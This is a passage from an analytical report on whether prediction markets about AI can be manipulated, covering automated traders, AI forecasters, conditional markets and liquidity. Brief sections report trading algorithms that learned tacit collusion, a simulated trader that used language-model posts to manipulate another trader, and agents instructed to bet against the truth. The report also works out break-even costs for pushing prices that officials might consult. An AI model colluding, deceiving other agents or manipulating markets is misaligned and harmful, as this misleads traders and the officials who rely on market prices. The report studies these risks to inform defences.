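| Polymarket trades in the last 15 minutes before settlement (Bitquery) | Same | 55% |
| Polymarket trades more than a week before settlement (Bitquery) | Same | 16% |
| Polymarket 15-minute crypto contracts (Armani) | At least 1,000 trades over 10 or more days | 62% |
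| Polymarket crypto contracts of four hours or longer (Armani) | Same | 31% |
| Kalshi election markets (*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*) | More than 5,000 trades | 79% |

Estimates of automated trading depend heavily on how it is defined. When Bitquery timed completed trades instead of orders, the share of Polymarket's money attributed to automated traders rose from 28% to 44%, though that count may include people whose standing offers filled while they slept. Automation is also growing, and by August 2026 nearly half of the money traded on Polymarket had an automated wallet on at least one side.

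AI contracts usually run for weeks or months, so the 16% figure is probably the closest for most of their trading. But it may miss many language-model agents, because one that wakes up every half hour to read the news can easily look like a person. Copy trading causes the opposite error, because its tools route ordinary people's money through programs, as the crypto news site ChainCatcher notes. Some of the money counted as automated therefore belongs to people who only chose which traders to copy.

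### What arbitrage programs correct

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for arbitrage in Polymarket contracts that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. A Yes share and a No share in the same contract together pay out a dollar, so anyone who buys both for 95 cents is sure of a five-cent profit. When a question has several possible answers, such as which company will have the best model, exactly one answer wins, so the Yes prices of all the answers should also add up to a dollar.

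They found at least one such opportunity in 7,051 of 17,218 Yes-or-No contracts and in 662 of 1,578 questions with several answers. From completed trades, they estimated that traders made $39.6 million from these inconsistencies, about $10.6 million from pairs of Yes and No shares and about $29 million from combinations of answers to the same question. Ten accounts made a fifth of the total. Prices on separate questions can also be inconsistent with each other, but they found only 13 suitable pairs, all about the 2024 US election, and traders had made about $95,000 from them.

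The count of opportunities is less reliable than the estimate of profits. Saguillo and colleagues took each share's price from its latest trades, and set the price to zero if nobody had traded the share for about two and a half hours. If Yes trades at 60 cents and nobody has traded No for that long, the pair seems to cost 60 cents, even though No shares are not available for free. This may be why the pair looked too cheap in every apparent gap between Yes and No, and why the typical pair seemed to cost about 60 cents.

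The study did not time how quickly the gaps closed. Its profit estimate treats all of a trader's purchases within about an hour as one deal, so it may include traders who bought Yes, watched the price rise, and then bought No to lock in the gain, which is a successful bet but doesn't correct an inconsistency. Among the questions with several answers, those with any opportunities had about 100 each on average, so traders did not remove inconsistencies for good. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time. It began charging them in January 2026 and has since extended them to more kinds of contract, according to Armani, so small gaps may now be less profitable to close.

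Manipulated prices can still be consistent with each other. If someone pushes Yes from 40 to 60 cents and No falls from 60 to 40, the pair still costs a dollar, so an arbitrage program that compares the two prices has no gap to trade on.

When a question has several answers, pushing the price of one makes the prices inconsistent, but arbitrage corrects only part of the error and spreads the rest to the other answers. Suppose a market gives Google a 50% chance of having the best model, OpenAI 30% and Anthropic 20%, and someone pushes Anthropic to 40%. The prices now add up to 120%, so a program can buy No on all three companies for $1.80 and collect $2, since two of them must lose. If the three contracts are equally liquid, this lowers each price by about seven points, to 43%, 23% and 33%. That undoes a third of the push but leaves Google and OpenAI too cheap. Buying No on several answers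 was the most profitable strategy that Saguillo and colleagues found, at $17.3 million.

Programs can also compare prices across platforms, but this is risky for AI contracts because the platforms' rules differ. A program that responded to a price difference by betting against Google in Polymarket's October 2026 leaderboard contract and for Google's model in Kalshi's would have lost both bets.

### Whether AI systems can beat the price

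To correct a manipulated price that is still consistent with related prices, a program needs a better estimate of the probability than the market price. Forecasting tests often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

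AI systems have become good forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison adjusted statistically for differences in the questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reported that professional forecasters still beat the best of 173 automated forecasters in a contest on questions that settled between January and May 2026.

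Beating the market is harder than matching human forecasters. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price for half of its questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, compared 527 entries with the market. It found that 442 did significantly worse, and none beat the market after correcting for multiple comparisons. Cassi AI's system and the median superforecaster came closest.

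That comparison was slightly unfair to the forecasters, because they saw a price from ten days before their forecasts were due, while the benchmark compares them with the price on the due date. Even so, three-quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard did no better than they would have by repeating the older price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

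A test on sports forecasting gave a similar result. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents forecast all 104 matches. The best agent nearly matched the betting market, with an error score of 0.471 against the market's 0.469.

One exception is *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which reports a Brier score of 0.075 for a system that could see the market price, compared with 0.096 for the price alone (lower is better). That gain is equivalent to removing an error of about 14 percentage points from the price on every question. Part of it could come from newer information, because the questions came from ForecastBench, where the displayed price is old by the time forecasts are due.

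Small distortions barely change Brier scores. Pushing a price five points away from the true probability adds only 0.0025 to the expected score. A system could match the market's score over hundreds of questions and still fail to detect that one price was five points too high.

A trader also has to beat the price by more than the cost of trading. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their stake. On Polymarket, where they could search for any contract, they lost an average of 1.1% in four weeks, though one made no trades and another made only 18.

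These results probably understate what language-model agents can now do, because newer models have replaced all six and the agents could only accept existing offers, which meant paying the spread on every trade. Their Kalshi results also depended mostly on weather markets, which accounted for 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. In live tests on shares and cryptocurrencies, *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that some agents made a profit but no model did so consistently.

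Some automated accounts make money, but they may not do so by forecasting better. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Silverman, Popper and Patino, 2026) examined Polymarket wallets active since the start of 2025. It counted a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active, or made 1,000 trades in all. As a group, these wallets made $131 million, although most lost money. Joshua Della Vedova, the finance professor who devised the definition, found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than bots but bought later and paid more. For example, a trader who pays 95 cents a share loses money on average even if they are right nine times in ten.

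The profit of automated traders as a group depends on the period and the definition used. The wallets that Bitquery classified as automated lost about $473,000 before fees, and $2.8 million after them, on contracts that opened and settled between 11 and 19 August 2026.

Data from Kalshi's election markets give more support to the idea that programs correct prices. Traders with more than 5,000 trades earned 1.5% on the money they traded, while people who traded once lost 56%. The busiest group also made most of the large trades, which move prices furthest. These results are consistent with skilled traders, many of them probably automated, keeping prices accurate, but they don't show how those traders would respond to attempts to manipulate prices.

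The most direct evidence on whether automated traders correct manipulated prices is Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold. Most of each deliberate price change persisted, even though automated traders were active there. However, those programs predate the current generation of AI models, and their owners had little to gain from correcting a price.

### Agents that might follow a push

Many AI forecasters rely heavily on the market price when they can see it. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), every model given the price converged on it without reliably beating it. Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also stayed close to the market's probabilities when the prompt included them. This is usually sensible, because the price is a good forecast. But it also makes an agent less likely to disagree with a price that someone has manipulated.

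For example, suppose an agent's own research gives a probability of 40%, and its final forecast gives 80% of the weight to the market price. If someone pushes the price from 40% to 60%, the agent's forecast becomes 56%. It now sees the market as overpriced by four points instead of 20. The spread and fees may cost more than it could gain by trading, so it may leave the price where it is. Someone who then asks the agent for a second opinion will get a number close to the manipulated price.

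No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI agents follow a deliberately pushed price, so their response has to be inferred from how they treat ordinary prices. Related evidence is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. It also describes a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread until it produced bubbles. None of the studies in the survey measured herding among agents in live trading.

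Whether agents resist an attempt to push the price probably depends on how much they know independently of it. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices tracked an asset's underlying value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The models that traded more aggressively to close the gap between price and value helped most. An agent trading a leaderboard contract has something similar to compare the price with, but an agent trading a long-range AGI contract doesn't. In the simulation by Smart and colleagues, weak and moderate herding made little difference to recovery, so the main concern is agents that rely completely on the price.

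Agents that share a model can also make the same mistake at the same time. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, trade on quiz questions with two possible answers. An automated market maker used the logarithmic rule. The correlation between two agents' errors was about 0.70. The researchers turned this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

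effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

With ten agents and a correlation of 0.70, the effective number of agents is 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / 0.70, also about 1.4. In the experiment, markets with five to 40 agents chose the right answer 66% to 70% of the time, no better than one agent alone. Mixing two model families raised the effective number to a little over two.

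Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimization, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which could exaggerate shared errors. Larger models might also behave differently, although a 70-billion-parameter model showed a similar increase.

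In some runs, the researchers told some of the agents to bet against the truth. The market was right 68% of the time with one such agent in ten and 59% of the time with five in ten, where guessing would give 50%. These results show that hostile agents can damage a market of AI traders, but not whether the honest agents were misled, because those agents were almost always 90% to 100% confident in their answers and the rules tied their bets to that confidence.

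Copy-trading programs are the automated traders most likely to amplify manipulation, since they would copy a bluff like the one in the previous section within seconds. The bluffer could first attract followers by building a good record on easy contracts. Nobody appears to have measured how much this moves prices.

### Algorithms that learn to collude or mislead

Some trading programs learn by trial and error, repeating the kinds of order that have made money. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by the finance researchers Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, reports simulations of such programs in a market similar to Kyle's, which the theory section describes. Several programs had information about an asset's value. They learned to trade on it more cautiously than they would have if they had been competing, so they all earned more and the price reflected less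 of the information. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two causes. In markets with little random trading, the programs learned a form of punishment. When the price suggested that one of them had traded aggressively, the others did the same, and profits fell for a while. In markets with a lot of random trading, aggressive orders sometimes lost money by bad luck, and the programs stopped placing them even though they would have been profitable on average.

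If the informed programs in a prediction market learned the same caution, they would bet less against a price push, and it would last longer. The simulated programs learned over a very large number of rounds with the same opponents. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts offer similar repetition, at 288 a day. A contract on when a particular AI model will be released settles once, so a program has little chance to learn how its rivals react. A market-making program that works across thousands of contracts might still bring caution learned elsewhere to an AI contract.

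Computer scientists Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman studied spoofing, in which a trader tries to mislead others about demand by posting offers they plan to cancel before anyone accepts. In their simulated market, some traders ignored the order book and others learned from it. Those who learned from it made prices more accurate in normal conditions, but a simple spoofing strategy misled them and distorted the price. Wang and Wellman wrote the spoofing strategy themselves, so their work shows that spoofing can mislead trading programs, but not whether programs would discover it on their own.

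Programs can at least discover other ways to mislead. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulated trader that controlled a language model posting on a social feed. The trader learned from its own profits how to use the posts to manipulate another trader, which bought and sold based on the feed's mood. This raised the first trader's profit by about 50%.

Nobody seems to have repeated any of these simulations with event contracts. Spoofing is the easiest to imagine in these markets, because a single new offer in a thin AI contract can move the midpoint that Polymarket publishes as the probability. But automation makes spoofing riskier, since a fast program is more likely to accept the offer than a person checking prices once a day.

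### What automation changes for a manipulator

Software makes it easy to push a price repeatedly. A person defending a price of 60% has to keep watching it, while a program can buy again whenever the price drops. Automation doesn't remove the trading losses, and splitting a purchase doesn't reduce them. Under the logarithmic rule, 50 small purchases cost the same as one large one if nobody trades in between. Splitting mainly makes the activity harder to recognize. Speed also matters just before a market settles, as in the Bitcoin trades that Dai and colleagues found in the last ten seconds.

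One program can run many accounts, trading different amounts at different times, so that one buyer looks like many. The accounts can also wash trade with each other to make the contract look busy. Running many accounts is harder on platforms that check customers' identities, but a new Polymarket wallet costs almost nothing.

Language models also make it easy to write comments and news stories that would explain a sudden price change, and both people and trading programs may believe them. In tests on AI stock traders, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) found that fabricated news blended into the traders' usual feed changed their decisions 46% of the time. Event contracts might be more vulnerable than stocks, since a rumor about a pause in training can be hard to disprove for days. If the manipulator also pushes the price, an agent that checks the rumor against the market will see a price that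 seems to confirm it.

Ars Technica's *The US is betting on AI to catch insider trading* (2026) reports that the CFTC also uses AI to analyze trading patterns and flag possible manipulation. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said the results help the agency decide where to investigate and when to subpoena a trader. The agency can subpoena payment records, the kind of evidence investigators used in the Google case.

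## When distorting an AI forecast would pay

A trader who distorts a price to influence a decision gains only if the decision maker acts on that price. Whether the gain exceeds the trading loss depends on who consults prediction markets about AI, what the decision is worth to the trader, and how much a false price changes the decision maker's mind.

### Who uses market prices for decisions about AI

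No government body, standards group or AI company is known to tie any decision about AI to a market price. AI companies' safety frameworks instead rely on "tripwires", model abilities that could pose catastrophic risks and would oblige the company to add protections. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks by December 2024, and sixteen companies had announced plans for similar ones. Someone who wanted to set off a tripwire, or avoid one, would have to distort the evidence about the model rather than a market price.

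Governments have studied prediction markets more than they have used them. In February 2026, the US Federal Reserve Board released a working paper on how accurately prices from a regulated exchange forecast the economy (Katten, *Trading On Tomorrow*, 2026). The CIA, other US intelligence agencies, British government analysts, Google and Microsoft have tried internal prediction markets, but all the trials were small, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026).

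The Asterisk essay's author, who set up Google's current internal market, doubts that a policymaker choosing an AI regulation would learn much from the existing AI contracts. Kalshi's contracts on the best model this week cover too short a period to guide a decision, and they settle on Arena, which the author says AI experts do not consider a credible measure. The author now runs a company that provides AI forecasters, which compete with markets, but Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, which favors markets, makes a similar complaint. It calls the contracts too coarse to help forecast AI's economic effects and asks for better-funded ones on benchmarks and specific abilities.

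For now, prices are more likely to reach officials through the news. An official who reads that traders put the chance of a training pause at 40% may cite the number in a meeting without having seen the contract.

Proposals to give prices a formal role differ in how much power the prices would have. In the mildest version, a government runs markets on questions it cares about and treats the prices as advice. For example, the Tony Blair Institute's *A Prediction (Worth Testing)* (2022) suggests that US health officials could have run a market in early 2020 on whether they would later judge that recommending masks had been the better policy.

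In a stronger version, a high forecast probability of a dangerous event triggers a review or a restriction. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes this for AI, but with forecasting models instead of a market. A government or outside agency would build the models and give them read-only access to every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the chance of events such as a biological disaster over the next one to twelve months. Nobody could move these forecasts by trading, though a laboratory might try to influence them through what it writes in its notes.

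The most ambitious proposal is futarchy, which Robin Hanson put forward in 2000 with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters and their representatives would choose how to measure national welfare, and traders would bet on whether a policy would raise it. If market prices implied higher welfare with the policy than without it, the policy would become law. Hanson has also suggested a smaller step, in which legislatures would keep their role but could not pass a bill if prices clearly implied that it would reduce welfare. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the cryptocurrency project Gnosis governs itself partly by futarchy. No government appears to have adopted futarchy for AI or anything else.

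### How much money is in AI contracts

Trading concentrates on the next month's rankings. Accrue's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of June* (2026) shows $1.1 million traded on that contract while it was still open, and the total passed $2.2 million before the deadline. The xAI contract in the same group had drawn 1,255 traders, according to *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of June* by Struct, which runs the Polymarket Explorer site. Contracts with later deadlines attract far fewer traders. In mid-2026, Struct's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* showed 71 traders on whether a model would reach 1650 points by December.

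| Polymarket contract | Date of reading | Total traded | Traders | Listed liquidity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic first at the end of June 2026 | Before mid-June 2026 | $1.1 million | Not listed | $37,000 | Accrue |
| xAI first at the end of June 2026 | Before the June deadline | $852,405 | 1,255 | $46,211 | Struct |
| Any model reaches 1650 by the end of 2026 | Mid-2026 | $5,844 | 71 | $5,788 | Struct |
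| A long shot to be first at the end of 2026 | June 2026 | $2,000 | 40 | $41,764 | Struct |

The last row shows that listed liquidity, like volume, can be a poor guide to depth. Only 40 people had traded the long shot, yet it had higher listed liquidity than the Anthropic contract. The long shot's last price went from 0.8 cents to 0.3 and then to 1.3 within about a day, while the purchases of Yes on Struct's list came to less than $5. The liquidity figure seems to count offers far from the current price, which do little to keep the price steady.

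The same is true of the whole June group. Orrery's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* listed $1.4 million of liquidity across its 19 contracts, but the Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts together had less than $90,000 of it.

Even the offers near the price are spread out. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), a study of Polymarket's order books, found that in the typical contract, the best price level on each side held 13.6% of the money in the nearest ten levels, compared with 10% if offers were spread evenly. If all $37,000 in the Anthropic contract had been within those ten levels, only about $5,000 would have been at the best prices, counting buyers and sellers together.

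Volume can mislead by even more. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* lists $29.0 million of trading on that question for January 2026. That is more than the $25 million Asterisk found for all contracts on which laboratory would lead on a given date. About $7.5 million of the January total was on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that lost. If Accrue's total counts each share as a dollar, as Polymarket's did in the 2024 election, and Meituan shares sold for a tenth of a cent, traders spent about $7,500 on them.

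### A break-even calculation

A push pays, on average, if

value of the decision × change in its probability > expected loss per push × number of pushes

Calculating the right-hand side requires a measure of market depth. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* estimates depth from 173.7 million trades. For each contract, the researchers compared buyers' net spending with the change in price, excluding periods of unusually large moves. In 2024 and 2025, a five-point move in the typical technology contract was associated with about $8,100 of net buying, compared with about $21,800 across all contracts and $110,200 in sports. The estimates exclude thinly traded contracts, such as one with 40 traders, because they cover only contracts with at least 1,000 trades, and only the 43% of those where the link between money and price was clear enough to measure.

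An automated market maker using the logarithmic rule would match the technology figure if b were about $77,300. A trader who pushed such a market from a correct 50% to 60% would spend about $17,250 and lose about $1,580 of it on average, by the formula in the theory section. The match is rough because someone buying quickly would probably move an order book further than the same money spread over ordinary trading.

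Suppose a company would gain $10 million if a government agency postponed a new rule on AI for a year. The agency's staff watch a contract on whether a Chinese company will lead the Arena ranking by December, since a high price supports the argument that the rule would cause the country to lose its lead. The company pushes the price to 60%. Every day for a month, other traders push the price back and the company raises it again. Its expected loss is 30 × $1,580, or about $47,000.

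Dividing that by $10 million gives 0.47%, so the campaign breaks even if it raises the chance of a postponement by about half a percentage point, for example from 40% to 40.5%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expected loss | Break-even rise in the chance of postponement |
|---|---|---|
| None | $47,300 | 0.47 points |
| Push to 55% instead of 60% | $11,700 | 0.12 points |
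| Push to 70% | $202,000 | 2.0 points |
| One push, just before the decision | $1,580 | 0.02 points |
| Traders undo the push every hour | $1.14 million | 11.4 points |
| Market as deep as the typical sports contract | $640,000 | 6.4 points |
| Postponement worth $500,000 | $47,300 | 9.5 points |

The number of times a company must push the price matters most here, and the evidence on it is unsettled. On TradeSports, other traders undid a 44-point plunge in minutes, while on Manifold they undid only a quarter of a five-point push in a week. A company that knows when the agency will check the price needs to push it only once.

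The company would also have to risk more than its expected loss. The 30 pushes would tie up about $517,000. The company would lose all of it if no Chinese company led in December, and make about $423,000 if one did. Many firms could bear that risk, but a manager might have trouble explaining the loss.

Nobody has measured how much a distorted forecast changes the decision's probability. If officials ignore prediction markets, as they probably do for most decisions about AI today, the change is zero and distorting the forecast would not be profitable. The calculation therefore describes what would happen if governments began to rely on thin markets, and the low break-even figures are a reason for caution before they do.

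A fixed trigger would make the manipulator's job much easier. Suppose the agency had promised to review the rule if the price reached 50%, and the price was correct at 48%. Raising it to 50% would take about $3,000 and lose the manipulator about $62 on average. An official who weighs the price along with other evidence would barely notice a two-point change, but under the trigger that change would determine whether the review happens.

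Moving a price to get news coverage costs more. Only about 1.4% of the large price moves in the Polymarket study led to a news citation of the contract's odds within a week. Dividing the money spent on a five-point move by the chance of a citation gives $0.7 million to $1.0 million per cited move, whether the contracts are obscure or prominent, because journalists rarely quote the ones that are cheap to move. The trader still owns the shares, though, so most of that money isn't lost. If the right price is 50%, a five-point push loses about 5% of the money on average, so the expected loss per cited move would be roughly $33,000 to $48,000.

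This estimate assumes that journalists quote artificial moves as often as real ones. They probably quote artificial moves less, because many real moves come with news that reporters would have covered anyway. Technology contracts look particularly unsuitable for attracting press coverage this way. In 2025, journalists cited them slightly less often after a large move than in ordinary weeks, perhaps because reporters cover product launches directly and rarely need the odds.

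### If the decision maker suspects a push

If officials discount suspicious prices, as they may say they would, a push has to go unnoticed as well as move the price. If the agency spots and ignores nine pushes in ten, each one it misses must raise the chance of a postponement by 4.7 percentage points, instead of 0.47, for the campaign to break even.

Distorted prices are hard to spot. The Polymarket study flagged price moves of at least five points that came with trading that was unusually one-sided for that contract. It found 44,976 such moves across 9,590 contracts in two years. The researchers do not attribute any of them to manipulation, and news or ordinary trading could explain most. An official who ignored every flagged price would lose a lot of good information, and the Exeter experiment showed how harmful such distrust can be. A manipulator could also stay below the threshold by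 moving the price in several small steps, though other traders might reverse the first step before the manipulator finished.

The researchers suggest that journalists report a price as they would a poll, giving the platform, the contract's wording, the time, the recent volume and whether the latest move came with extreme buying or selling. An official could ask for the same details. They would expose a sudden push in a thinly traded contract but would help little against a slow push in a heavily traded one.

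The manipulator's opponents are another defense. The rule's supporters also care about the postponement, and if the price is too high they can buy No. In an ordinary contract they expect to make money by correcting the price, but that advantage can disappear when the contract is conditional on the decision itself.

### Conditional contracts

A conditional contract counts only if the decision maker makes a specified decision. Otherwise, traders get their stakes back, as in the two-developer example in the laboratory section. The Tony Blair Institute suggests that a school board could choose among three literacy programs this way. People would trade over the summer, the board would adopt the program with the highest price, and at the end of the school year it would pay the winners in that program's market.

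Suppose an agency is deciding whether to require licenses for very large training runs. It opens two contracts on whether AI will cause a serious accident before 2030, one that counts only if the agency adopts the rule and one that counts only if it does not. The right prices are 10% with the rule and 20% without it, and the agency will choose the option with the lower price.

A company that opposes the rule buys Yes in the with-rule contract until its price reaches 25%. In a market as deep as the one in the break-even calculation, this takes about $14,100. The agency now sees forecasts of 25% with the rule and 20% without it, and drops the rule. The with-rule trades are then void, so the company gets its $14,100 back, having lost the use of the money for a few weeks.

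The push costs the company more only if the agency adopts the rule anyway, because the trades then stand and the company expects to lose about $5,600. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected loss is $280.

Correcting the price is much less attractive. A trader would need to buy about $70,800 of No shares to push it from 25% back to 10%. The agency would then adopt the rule, and the trader could expect to make $5,600 by 2030, a return of under 3% a year. A trader with $10,000 could lower the price only to about 22%. The agency would still drop the rule, and the trader would get the stake back with no profit. Small traders therefore gain from correcting the price only if enough others join in.

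Supporters of the rule can use the same trick by raising the price of an accident in the other contract. If both sides do this, the side that fails to block the option it dislikes pays for its trades, while the other side gets a refund. The two prices may then reflect which side was willing to risk more money.

As the two-developer example showed, a trader can gain this way even without an outside interest in the decision. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), Othman and Sandholm proved that all decision markets of certain types have this weakness.

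### Why a conditional price may not measure a policy's effect

Even without manipulation, a conditional price gives only the chance of an accident in the cases where a policy is adopted. Those cases may differ from the rest in other ways, so the price may not show how the policy itself affects the risk, which is what an official wants to know.

Suppose a contract is on whether AI will cause a serious accident if the government orders a pause in training, and there is a 20% chance that the next models will be dangerous. Dangerous models cause an accident 50% of the time without a pause and 30% of the time with one. For safe models the figures are 2% and 1%. The pause lowers the risk in both cases, and ordering it at random would cut the overall chance of an accident from about 12% to 7%.

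But governments are more likely to order a pause when models are dangerous. Suppose officials would order one 90% of the time if the models were dangerous and 5% of the time if they were safe. The correct price of an accident is then 25% given a pause and 3% given no pause. An official who read these prices as the effects of the policy would wrongly conclude that pausing makes accidents about eight times as likely. Abaluck's forecasts would have the same problem if they estimated the chance of a disaster conditional on a company releasing its model, because a company is more likely to release a model that looks safe.

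Hanson calls this decision selection bias. He expects it to be rare if the market price determines the decision, or if the officials who decide can trade, because the price would already reflect what they know. Critics reply that a policy's adoption would still give traders information. If traders expect the market to approve a pause only when many of them have seen signs of danger, approval is evidence of danger, and a rational trader will bid up the contract on an accident given a pause. A trader who bet only on the pause's true effect would lose money.

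The agency can remove the bias by deciding a small share of cases by coin toss and counting only the bets on those cases, so that the cases with and without the policy are alike. But if it does this 1% of the time and follows the price in the other 99%, manipulation becomes even cheaper. Bets on the licensing rule would count only if a coin toss was held and favored the rule, which would happen once in 200 cases. The company's expected loss would fall from $5,600 to $28. Traders who corrected the price would also be paid only once in 200 cases, and their money would be locked up in the meantime.

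There is little practical experience to settle these arguments. Metaculus has tried conditional questions for policy, but according to Asterisk, the people who might have used the answers did not, and forecasters found the questions technically difficult.

### Questions that take years to settle

The AI questions that matter most to governments rarely concern the near term. Astral Codex Ten's wish list of questions for markets to answer includes whether scaling up today's methods will lead to AGI, whether AI will be misaligned, and whether selling US chips to China will help it win the AI race. The post points out that such questions tend to have distant deadlines, depend on a condition, or be hard to settle.

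A distant deadline makes a market's price less reliable even when nobody is manipulating it. Suppose the true chance of an event is 20%, and a trader can earn 4% a year on a safe bond. Buying a share and holding it to settlement makes sense only if the expected return is more than 4% a year. The table shows how far the price must be from 20% before buying makes sense.

| Time to settlement | Buying No beats the bond if the price is above | Buying Yes beats the bond if the price is below |
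|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| 1 year | 23% | 19% |
| 5 years | 34% | 16% |
| 10 years | 46% | 14% |

In a ten-year contract, a patient trader has no reason to put in new money at any price between 14% and 46%, even before counting risk or fees. Somebody who pushed the price from 20% to 40% might therefore not have to trade again to keep it there. In the market used above, they would need about $22,200 and would lose about $7,100 on average, plus roughly $10,700 in forgone interest over the ten years.

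People who already own Yes shares can partly correct an inflated price, because selling at 40 cents frees their money instead of tying it up. Traders who expect the price to fall soon can also buy No and sell it without waiting ten years. Both corrections depend on how many people are trading, and few people trade contracts that resolve far in the future. The Tony Blair Institute suggests paying winners in a stock index fund or government bonds, so that their money keeps earning returns while they wait.

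Some outcomes also change what a payout is worth. A Yes share on human extinction can never pay anyone, while a No share pays whenever someone is left to collect. If the deadline is close, a trader who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and one who puts it at 0.1% should therefore both be willing to buy No at 95 cents. Only people hoping to resell their Yes shares to someone more worried have a reason to hold the Yes price up, so it will be near zero whatever traders believe.

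A milder form of the problem affects contracts on AGI. If traders think AGI would make them so rich that an extra dollar would matter half as much to them, a contract with a true chance of 40% should trade at about 25%. If they expect to lose their jobs, an extra dollar would matter more and the price would be too high. Outsiders cannot correct for this without knowing what traders expect life after AGI to be like.

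*Save 2050* (2026) proposes a system for forecasting the middle of the century that would settle distant questions in stages. Like a futures exchange, the system would regularly revalue positions and let traders transfer them. It would also use peer prediction, which rewards forecasters according to how their answers compare with other people's when the truth is not yet known. Traders would not have to wait until 2050 for their money, but if each stage paid out according to the market's own price on a set date, a trader could profit directly by pushing the price on that date, as the Bitcoin traders did on Polymarket.

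## How liquidity, subsidies and market rules change robustness

A company that pushed a typical technology contract from 50% to 60% every day for a month would lose about $47,000, a small sum compared with the value of many government decisions. Exchanges, sponsors and regulators can raise that cost, restrict who may trade, or protect the figure used to settle the contract. People who rely on the prices can also make a false price less useful to a manipulator. Researchers have tested only some of these defenses, and manipulators may be able to get around most of them.

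### Deeper markets

Doubling the liquidity parameter b in the logarithmic rule doubles the cost of pushing the price, but it also doubles both the money other traders need to reverse the push and their expected profit from doing so. Moving a contract from a false 60% back to a correct 30% earns about $18 on average with b at $100. With b at $1 million, it earns about $184,000 but takes a stake of $693,000. A deeper market therefore attracts better-funded traders, and it needs them to correct a false price. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed hundreds of prices on Manifold and found that markets with more traders recovered somewhat faster, but even the largest were small.

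Liquid markets are not reliably more accurate. In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008), the economist Paul Tetlock studied short-term TradeSports contracts on sports and financial events. Greater liquidity did not bring prices closer to the outcomes, and sometimes it went with larger errors. Tetlock suggested that people who leave standing offers may not realize that better-informed traders are the ones accepting them. If so, a large volume of old offers would slow the price's response to new information.

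Data from the 2024 US election are consistent with this. In *Prediction Markets?* (2025), Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang compared more than 2,500 political contracts over the last five weeks of the campaign. On PredictIt, a small exchange with an $850 limit on each position, 93% of contracts predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. However, the platforms listed different questions, and one election settled most of them, so these are far fewer than 2,500 independent tests.

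In the Kalshi data that Macey and Enriques summarize, prices became more accurate as settlement approached. Contracts also tend to be busiest near settlement, so busy contracts can be more accurate than quiet ones because there is less left to predict. A fair test of liquidity's effect would compare contracts with the same time left to run.

Manipulation can even increase market depth. Dai and colleagues studied the late trades that changed the outcome of Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts, and found more outstanding offers on Binance when the contracts came closest to settling the other way. Dealers lose money to better-informed traders, but a manipulator's order isn't based on better information, so dealers could offer more. Bitcoin became easier to trade, but its price became less informative.

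The depth of an order book changes by the hour, so a manipulator can wait for a deep market to become shallow. Of the five-minute windows that Dai and colleagues classified as manipulated, 56% fell overnight and 44% at weekends, compared with 40% and 27% of normal windows. Average depth over a month is therefore a poor guide to the cost of moving the price at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. An automated market maker prevents this kind of waiting because its liquidity parameter, b, does not change overnight.

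### What a subsidy buys

A sponsor can create depth by funding an automated market maker. Under the logarithmic rule, the sponsor's total loss depends only on the first and last prices, because the market maker pays each trader for moving the price from where the previous one left it. If a yes-or-no question opens at 50% and the event happens, the traders together gain b × ln(last price / 50%). The last price cannot exceed 100%, so the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or about $6,930 when b is $10,000.

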